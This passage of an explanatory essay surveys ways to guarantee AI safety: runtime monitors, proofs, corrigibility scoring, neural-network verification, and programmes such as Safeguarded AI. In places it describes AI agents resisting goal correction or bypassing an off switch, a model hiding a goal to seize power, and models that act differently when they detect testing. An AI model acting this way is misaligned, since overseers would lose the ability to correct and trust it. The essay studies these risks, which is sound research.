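The author does most of the work, because the author has to find the proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI system restricted in this way must give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Necula and Lee's policy mainly restricted which parts of memory a program may use. It would be far harder to prove that a planner with millions of learned numbers keeps the aisle rule, unless the update includes a routine that checks each command.

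### Enforcing what nobody can decide

A routine of that kind is a runtime filter, which checks each output as the system runs and replaces any that break the specification. In Melo and colleagues' version, the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any AI, as long as both the AI and the judge halt.

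A filter can guarantee a property that no algorithm can decide. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain how in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, which compares checking a program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it beforehand. Checking in advance works only for decidable properties, unless the checker also rejects some good programs. Monitoring and rewriting can also enforce some undecidable properties.

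One of their examples is a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever break this rule. But a monitor can check each step before it runs and stop the program if that step would write there, like the interpreter that protected the warehouse's goal file. This guarantees that the program never breaks the rule, without anyone having to find out whether it would have done so unmonitored.

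Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that a monitor can't. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have done without the file, and that comparison might never finish. But we can rewrite the program so that the file never appears when it lists the folder. If the program would have ignored the file, its behaviour stays the same, and if it would have reacted to the file, it no longer can. Similarly, if the warehouse planner never receives workers' medical records or anything derived from them, we can guarantee that it won't treat workers differently because of those records.

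Hamlen and colleagues also show what these methods can't do. A monitor can't enforce a liveness property such as "the program eventually halts", because however long the program has run, halting later would still satisfy the rule. A monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce a rule that the program must never stop. A rewriter that has to leave the behaviour of good programs unchanged can't enforce some rules, such as the rule that a program must halt on at least one input.

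A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program, and then the first one uses it again. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program signals, whether it will ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

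Moving robots cause a similar problem. If a robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. If its sensors first detect a worker 1 metre ahead, no command can prevent a collision. This violates Melo and colleagues' assumption that the judge accepts at least one output for every input. The filter has to act earlier and keep the robot slow enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. If they cover 1 metre, the limit is about 1.4 metres per second. "The robot can always stop in time" is then an inductive invariant, provided that the sensors work, the brakes perform as expected and nobody steps into the robot's path less than 1 metre ahead.

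How the filter intervenes also matters. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which is about the computers that run industrial machinery, contrasts early monitors that could only stop a program with later ones that can replace, suppress or insert actions. A monitor that can only stop the program can't limit the damage, which could be serious if a forklift is holding a pallet above someone's head. According to the paper, enforcement still works when developers combine filters for safety properties, but this isn't true for every kind of rule.

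Gumbau Mezquita objects to testing because a system can misbehave on exactly the inputs that the tests leave out. This objection has less force against a runtime filter, which checks every command the system actually sends. But the filter can only catch misbehaviour that it can observe and that its rule covers. A filter for the aisle rule, for example, won't detect that a planner is giving one worker all the heaviest parcels.

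Filters and proofs also work well together. Hamlen's dissertation presents a system for Microsoft's .NET platform that rewrites programs to obey a policy and then formally proves that the rewritten code does so. Developers using such a system don't have to trust the rewriter. The proof should also be much easier to find than one for the original program, since the rewriter can insert the checks that the proof needs.

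### Letting people change the goal

A guarantee that protects a goal from change can also protect a mistake in that goal. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. Such a system must stay willing to accept correction even when its task changes.

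Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an agent five separate scores and weighting them so that the more important ones always win. In the simplest version, the agent makes a single choice. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or shut it down. The weights below are one choice that works:

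| What the score rewards | Possible scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the person | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| Avoiding effects that remove future options | −1 or 0 | 3 |
| Doing the task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The agent gains 2 × 7 = 14 points on the first score by waiting instead of acting. It can't lose anything on the second, because waiting leaves the switch usable. At worst, it loses 2 × 4 = 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for lost options and 2 for the task, or 13 in total. Waiting is therefore better by at least one point, whatever the task. Nayebi proves this for all weights with large enough gaps between them, and shows in the same way that the best policy is truthful and avoids unnecessary side effects.

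The drawback is that a person has to attend to every command. If the warehouse program sends one per second, someone has to approve 3,600 an hour. Nayebi also gives an example of an agent that is perfectly corrigible but does harm every time, because the person approves everything.

In practice an agent makes errors in learning its scores from data and in planning. Nayebi bounds the chance that, over many rounds, such an agent acts without approval, lies or causes a harmful side effect of the kind the fourth score penalises. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds because discounting makes late losses look negligible, as in Tětek and colleagues' example. If each round counts 0.3 times as much as the one before, the bound for ten rounds is about 73,000 times the bound for one.

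Widening the gaps between the weights is enough only for a very impatient agent, one that values each round less than a third as much as the round before. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes also limiting the size of the rewards.

Nayebi then considers an agent that an attacker may have rewritten. For the same reason as with the goal-switching agents, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible. The question again becomes decidable if it covers only the next H steps and there are finitely many possible histories to check.

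Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised test can certify safety over H steps. He defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation, but the test in his proof runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated rate of violations is below one in four. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would nearly always pass. Even with more runs, the test could show only that violations are rare. Checking whether any sequence of random events leads to a violation is at least as hard as some search problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast method. A short horizon therefore makes a proof of safety possible, but the proof is slow, and the fast test only estimates how often violations occur.

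*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version without making the agent perform worse. The new goal uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without any penalty, which presumably removes the advantage of actually resisting them. If the method works, it reduces the loss of performance from corrigibility, but the agent's goal is still only as stable as the intentions of whoever controls the updates.

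### Noise

Some undecidability proofs depend on perfect precision, which real machines never have. For example, Blondel and colleagues studied systems that store a Turing machine's entire tape in the digits of a few numbers. A tiny disturbance would wipe out all but the first digits.

In 2001, Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani studied which states a system can reach if such disturbances may push it slightly off course at every step, however small the pushes are. They call a system robust if arbitrarily small pushes don't let it reach any new states. An algorithm can decide whether a robust system ever reaches a given state by using two searches. The first runs the system and eventually confirms the state if the system reaches it. The second tests pushes of different sizes and eventually rules the state out if the system can't reach it under small enough pushes. For a robust system, one of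 the two searches always succeeds. Without robustness, the question remains undecidable in general.

In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved that if a system's states stay within a bounded region, adding a little random noise makes it possible to compute how much of its time the system spends in each part of that region in the long run. Under further conditions, an algorithm can compute these proportions quickly. Without noise, no algorithm can compute them for some simple systems. The noise makes the next few steps harder to predict but the long-run averages easier to compute.

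This is a poor way to guarantee a goal, because noise that can push a system into any state will eventually push it into a forbidden one. If the chance of that is one in a billion per step and the system takes ten steps per second, it will enter a forbidden state about once every three years. We could calculate that rate, which is useful, but we couldn't guarantee that it never happens.

Digital computers are also designed to suppress noise, by resetting each signal to 0 or 1. In 2001 Peter Gács showed that an infinite row of cells can compute reliably even if every cell makes occasional random errors, so noise doesn't remove undecidability from systems of unlimited size. The behaviour of a digital computer with a fixed amount of memory and a finite range of inputs is decidable in principle even without noise.

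### What each restriction buys

Developers can combine most of these restrictions. For example, a fixed core written entirely in a total language could contain both a runtime filter and a proof checker. The table's third column shows which sense of goal stability each guarantee covers: the stored text of the goal, the program's behaviour, or the outcome in the world.

| Restriction | Guarantee gained | Reading covered | Price |
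|---|---|---|---|
| Halting, with inputs of L bits | Trying every input decides whether the judge accepts every output | Behaviour | Up to 2<sup>L</sup> runs, and no open-ended operation |
| Total language | Every response arrives | Behaviour, but only that the program never freezes | Programmers must show that every loop ends |
| Proven parts | Any property that the permitted combinations preserve | Behaviour | Many properties don't survive combination |
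| Fixed core | A protected goal file never changes, and the rule that the core enforces holds through every update | Text, and behaviour for that rule | The system can't improve the core |
| Hardware limits | Maximum speed, force and reach | Outcome, in part | Slower and weaker machines |
| Updates that carry proofs | Every version obeys the policy | Behaviour | Someone must find the proofs, and good updates without one are lost |
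| Runtime filter | No output breaks the rule | Behaviour, mainly safety properties | Slower operation, and a safe alternative must always exist |
| Ranked scores | Waiting for approval is always the best choice | Behaviour, while the task itself may change | Constant human attention, and a bound that weakens with every round |
| Finite horizon | No violation in the next H steps | Behaviour, up to step H | Slow exhaustive checks, and no guarantee afterwards |
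| Random noise | Computable long-run frequencies | None, since a frequency isn't a guarantee | Less reliable computation |

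## How far do the results apply to trained neural networks?

The undecidability theorems don't apply directly to a trained neural network, because it always halts and its input has a maximum length. For example, a language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs. It also has finitely many possible outputs, because the computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits. If a program can recognise a bad answer, then whether the model ever gives one is decidable, because another program could try every input in turn.

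Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned over unlimited inputs. But she accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't cover language models with a fixed input length and finite precision. For these models, her argument relies on how much computation checking would take.

Undecidability comes back when the network runs in a loop and can write to a file, as an AI agent with tools and a growing memory does. The network's weights can store a Turing machine's table of rules. At each step, the code around the network gives it the machine's state and the symbol under the head, then carries out the network's output on a tape kept in the file. The network never changes and reads only these two items at a time, but if the table is that of a universal machine and the file can grow without limit, the whole system can run any program. No algorithm can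 then decide, for every starting file, whether the system will ever send a particular command.

A real disk is finite, so the question is still decidable in principle, but a one-terabyte file has 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> possible contents. In practice we need a proof that covers many cases at once, as we would if the disk were infinite. An inductive invariant helps here too, because the main step is proving that one pass through the loop preserves it. If the invariant and the surrounding code involve only a limited amount of data, that step concerns only a finite network.

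### Why checking a finite network is hard

Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output. This means we can quickly check a proposed bad input, but a fast method for always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of these problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

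We can see the difficulty by encoding a logic puzzle in a network. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and must decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all.

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
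3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 if its variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. If that combination of outputs sends a robot into an occupied aisle, proving the network safe means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A yearly competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks of this kind, half of them built from puzzles that have solutions. The organisers know the right answers in advance and can use them to catch bugs in the verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

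### How verifiers work

Verifiers calculate with whole ranges of inputs, so they don't have to try inputs one at a time. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1, computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and outputs a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, it calculates that their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be large at once.

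We can fix this by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x is at most 0, then a is 0, and if x is at least 0, then b is 0. In both cases the output is at most 1. The method always reaches an answer eventually, but each unit may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases.

A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. On this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1. The most successful verifiers combine linear bounds like these with branch and bound, and run thousands of cases in parallel on graphics chips.

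### What verifiers can do in 2026

The competition's regular track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them within the time limits. It proved the property in question in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108.

The competition's networks have between about 100 and 138 million parameters. These examples show what kinds of property the verifiers had to check:

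| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot obeys rules about the positions and speeds of two aircraft |
| Classifier for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | From every state in a bounded region, each step preserves a safety condition |
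| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The certificates are inductive invariants. Their designers merge the controller, a model of the machine it controls and the safety condition into a single network, so that one finite check can guarantee that the condition holds throughout an endless run. But these systems have only two to six state variables, and a warehouse has thousands.

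Most of the other properties are local, meaning they cover small changes to one known input. The sentence classifier receives each sentence as 30 numbers produced by a larger language model, which the proof doesn't cover. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but their creators shrank them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify.

Making a network easier to verify has a drawback. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that favours provable networks. One of them labelled 85% of a standard set of small photos correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of the set that the correct label would stay the same under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, and it ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 14%.

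The verifiers can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, while real computers round their results. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### A checker that can only ask questions

Agarwal's main result is that no checker can be sound, complete and fast at once. Her first argument is about how much computation checking requires. It relies on NP-completeness, or on Rice's theorem when the system being checked can run any program. Her second argument is about evidence, and she illustrates it with a very small example.

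A system has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. We call it aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A checker that tests finitely many inputs may test none in this range, and it would then have to classify both systems the same way, although only one is aligned.

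But a checker that reads the parameter can test whether θ is at most 0.05. This checker is sound, complete and fast, since it needs only one comparison. Agarwal's proof assumes that a fast checker can get information about a system only by querying it, although her definition gives the checker the system itself.

Even querying works well in this example if we choose the right input. If the system outputs 1 when x = 0.05, θ must be below 0.05 and the system is aligned. The only aligned system this test rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that any checker limited to n queries must miss a certain share of aligned systems, but that proof puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned wherever the checker's queries leave a gap. In practice, we would know which property we were checking and could choose the queries to suit it.

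Her experiment doesn't fit the assumption either. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square, then checked it with interval bounds, which are computed from the weights. The method certified a smaller square covering 49% of the area without testing any of its infinitely many points individually. For the whole square, the bounds guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002, so the method couldn't certify it. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of her theorem, but intervals are the crudest kind of bound, and branch and bound could probably settle the question for such a small network. The output may also fall below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

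Agarwal's conclusion still follows from the argument about running time. If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete checker is fast on every ReLU network. Developers who need a guarantee can give up completeness, which Agarwal lists as one of the achievable options.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further and argues that making AI safe through machine learning is logically impossible. One argument is again that safety is hard to check. For any logical formula with m variables, we can build a system that acts safely on an m-bit input if that input makes the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding this is as hard as proving that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. The proof is correct, and the result is close to that of Katz and colleagues.

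Yao then extends the result to systems that are allowed to fail sometimes. If the formula is false for only one of the 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, the system fails on a fraction 2<sup>−m</sup> of them. Checking therefore stays hard if we tolerate a failure rate below 2<sup>−m</sup>. Yao concludes that, for any sufficiently complex system, checking is hard even with a tolerance of one in a billion.

Yao's proof applies only when the tolerated failure rate is below 2<sup>−m</sup>, where m is the number of input bits, so it covers a smaller range of tolerances as systems get more complex. A tolerance of one in a billion is below that limit only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer that checks a billion per second can test them all in about half a second. For larger systems, the proof doesn't apply at this tolerance. Three billion random tests without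 a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, but this is an estimate, not a proof, and it is useful only if the tests resemble the inputs that the system will receive.

Yao expects critics to reply that worst cases are rare, and answers that a capable AI will search for the inputs on which safety fails. This confuses bad inputs with the theorem's worst cases, which are systems that are hard to check. Once a checker has proved that a system is safe on every input, there is no bad input to find. An AI could deliberately build a successor that is hard to check, but a sound checker would not approve it.

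Yao also argues geometrically that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would never find one. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin, which changes continuously with the parameters, is at least ε. Yao then claims that a tiny change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. That may be true if the margin is exactly ε, but if it is 2ε, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently close settings are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. In Agarwal's example, the aligned settings run from 0 to 0.05, which is 5% of the total.

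Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim that the safe settings have zero volume. Of 50,000 simple systems with random parameters, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%. If the claim were true, the chance of finding even one would have been zero.

### How slow is the worst case?

Gumbau Mezquita writes that, assuming P ≠ PSPACE, even one fixed finite system has specifications that no procedure can check in less than exponential time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory limited by a power of the input's length, however long it takes. P ≠ PSPACE means that some of these problems have no fast method in the sense used above.

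But a method can be too slow to count as fast and still be much quicker than exponential. For example, 2<sup>√n</sup> eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but when n is 10,000 it equals only 2<sup>100</sup>, while 2<sup>n</sup> is 2<sup>10,000</sup>. As far as anyone knows, P ≠ PSPACE could be true and every problem in PSPACE could still have a method with a running time in between, so the claim doesn't follow from the assumption.

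Until October 2026, Gumbau Mezquita could have used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. Since 3-SAT is in PSPACE, the claim would have followed. That month, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean. A similar hypothesis about harder problems in PSPACE might still be true.

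Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has now lost that support. This affects the most natural argument that verifying a ReLU network can take time exponential in the number of its inputs, which relies on the hypothesis and the encoding above, where n variables become n inputs. The bound may still be true for some other reason.

The refutation doesn't give us a fast verifier. To use the new algorithms, we would first have to translate the network into a logical formula. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logical operations, so a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights would become a formula with more than ten million variables. Even an algorithm that needed only 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for n variables would take about 2<sup>3,600</sup> steps, far more than the 2<sup>300</sup> cases we get by splitting on each of the network's 300 units.

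Network verification is also still NP-complete, because the proof never used the hypothesis. Whether P equals NP remains open. The undecidability theorems aren't affected, because they don't rest on any unproved assumption about running times and hold even for a checker with unlimited time.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Even with a much faster verifier, we would need to know which property to check. The seL4 team wrote its kernel with the proof in mind. A neural network's developers write only the training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well. Nobody designed the resulting program, it comes without a proof, and no part of it is labelled as the goal.

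The properties in the competition and the aisle rule mention only pixels, sensor readings and outputs, so developers can state them precisely. To prove that a network *has goal G*, we would need a condition on its weights, or on the function they compute, that distinguishes networks with that goal from those without it. This condition is easy to write in Agarwal's example because the single parameter determines the goal. For a goal such as "act in the interests of the staff", nobody can yet write such a condition for a large network.

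The rules for doing a task well can be much harder to write than a rule about what must never happen. We may need machine learning to plan good routes through a warehouse, but we can write the aisle rule in one sentence. Yao sees a contradiction in using machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for a task, and then having to write down all the rules for safety to make the result safe. This is a fair description of the problem with "avoid harm", but it isn't a contradiction, since the safety rules may be simple enough to write down even when the task rules are not.

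Developers mostly rely on tests instead. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests can never establish what a model has learned. He compares a model whose goal is to tell humans the truth with one whose goal is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on a certain date, and then lie. Both goals fit the same evidence until then. Since infinitely many goals fit any finite set of tests, he concludes that researchers can't know whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves.

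Arvan is right that passing tests doesn't logically rule out such a goal. The same is true of all predictions from experience, since every observation of the planets also fits the theory that gravity will stop tomorrow. We dismiss that theory because it is needlessly complicated, and we might hope that training favours simple goals too. But Arvan points out that language models can detect when people are testing them. Unlike planets, they could therefore behave differently when observed, which makes good test results weaker evidence than usual.

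Arvan's argument doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof can use the weights. Two models that would behave differently at midnight must differ somewhere in their weights or surrounding code, just as θ = 0.04 differs from θ = 0.06. If the weights are fixed and nothing in the input depends on the date or on whether the model has gained power, neither can trigger a change in the model's behaviour. Arvan says that interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, also covers only a tiny sample of situations. Most of it does, but the bounds that verifiers calculate from the weights cover every input in a range. The practical difficulty is that no one knows how to find a goal in the weights of a large model.

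### Turning an explanation into a proof

One line of research tries to derive proofs from explanations of how a trained network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

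The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A transformer gives each number in the sequence a weight, called attention, and mixes the numbers' contributions in proportion to their weights. These models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copy the number with the most attention in total. This leaves little room for error on a sequence such as 9, 9, 9, 10, where the 10 gets 3.4 units of attention and the three 9s get 3 in total.

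There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so we can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. The explanation allows a shorter proof that checks only simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. This is enough because the model mixes contributions in proportion, so if it is right on all the simple sequences related to a given sequence, it is right on that one too. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number.

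Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies and measured each proof's length by the arithmetic needed to carry it out:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup>, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the attention | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 70.2% |
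| A similar proof with cruder estimates of what is left over | 2<sup>21</sup>, about 2 million | 0.0003% |

Checking only simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than checking them all, and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The advantage grows with the length of the sequences. There are 2<sup>120</sup> sequences of 20 numbers, while the computation needed for the shorter method grows only with the square of the length. But even a guarantee of 95.3% would be no use for the aisle rule, because the model might still be wrong on nearly 800,000 sequences of four numbers.

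The low figure in the last row comes from parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. These parts mostly look like random noise, and in practice their effects largely cancel out. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it includes a reason why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their combined effect stays small.

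This problem gets worse in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to produce such proofs automatically using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a network's activity across many layers into features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most the layer could magnify it, then adds the layer's own error. If each of 12 layers could triple an error, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to more than 500.

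The researchers tried crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. They got meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's description of the network about 20% less accurate.

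For now, these proofs may be more useful for judging explanations than for guaranteeing behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them this way, because a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Wu and colleagues studied networks that learned group operations (adding hours on a clock is a simple example) and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

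## What follows for programmes that aim to prove AI systems safe?

Nobody yet knows how to find a goal in the weights of a large model, so the main programmes that aim to prove AI systems safe mostly look for proofs about an AI's actions, its plans or the software it writes, and treat the AI itself as a black box.

### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building AGI that provably meets requirements set by people. They argue that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so a proof can be about the actions. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

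This extends proof-carrying code from programs to actions. Like proof-carrying code, it handles undecidability by blocking every action that lacks a valid proof, including some safe ones. Greater intelligence doesn't help an AI forge a proof, since even a superintelligence "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". As with any proof, this assumes the axioms are consistent and the proof checker has no bugs.

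In the warehouse, the planner would send the command "robot 3 to aisle 9" with a proof that the aisle rule allows it, given the current sensor data. This would establish the rule on the behaviour reading, whatever the planner's goal. But a planner whose goal had become harmful could still look for harmful commands that satisfy the rule.

Tegmark has also tried to prove things about what a network has learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method for extracting a trained network's algorithm as a Python program. The researchers then prove the program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In his toy example, the program adds numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not only those in the training data. The proof is about the Python program, so getting the guarantee requires running that program instead of the network, or proving that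 the two always agree. Nobody has extracted a program like this from a large language model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, sets out a more general framework. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that no violation will happen or a sound upper bound on the probability of one.

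Suppose that, in the warehouse's world model, each of two sensors misses a person at most once in 100,000 times, and the sensors fail independently. Both then miss the same person at most once in 10 billion times. If robots approach occupied aisles 1,000 times a day, they make 3.65 million approaches in ten years. The chance that a robot enters an occupied aisle during those ten years because both sensors failed is therefore at most about 0.04%.

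Now suppose that dust from a broken pallet can blind both sensors at once. The arithmetic in the original proof was correct, but its world model wrongly assumed that the sensors fail independently. Without that assumption, we can only guarantee that both miss a person at most once in 100,000 times, which allows for 36 such failures over ten years.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a model of the world that covers every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to be complete. Where the model can't be exact, it should err on the side of caution if possible. The verifier doesn't have to be complete either.

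### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and first directed. In the original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's proposals before they took effect.

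Rapid progress in AI changed this plan. ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he needed would soon be developed without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled the machine learning work and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

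ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep the riskiest AI from becoming openly available. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

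Cybersecurity suits proofs unusually well. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concerns attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". The world model for such an attack is mainly a description of a computer, which engineers can make far more exact than a description of a hospital or a city. The call leaves out attackers who trick an employee into revealing a password, but ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. A US defence research project has already put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood determined attempts to break in.

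ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the call's plan, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties, then an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it. The plan includes a red team because a specification may be incomplete or leave out a real line of attack.

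It is too early to judge the results. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and in early December ARIA still described them as a test of whether AI can help produce such proofs. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of them. The team is now building and testing AI tools with companies.

| Programme | What the proof is about | Reading it could establish |
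|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems | Each action the AI recommends, and limits built into hardware | Behaviour, and outcome in part |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The AI's effects within a world model | Outcome, if the world model is right |
| Safeguarded AI, as planned in 2024 | Plans and controllers that an AI proposes | Outcome, if the world model is right |
| Safeguarded AI since 2026 | Software and hardware that AI helps to build | Behaviour of those products |

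These programmes would ensure part of what the designers' goal was meant to achieve, whether or not the AI still has that goal, but none would show that it does. They may still depend on the AI's goals to some extent. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### When the world model is wrong

In 2024 several researchers objected that such proofs would achieve little outside a computer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software and programming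 errors. Eliminating all those errors would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

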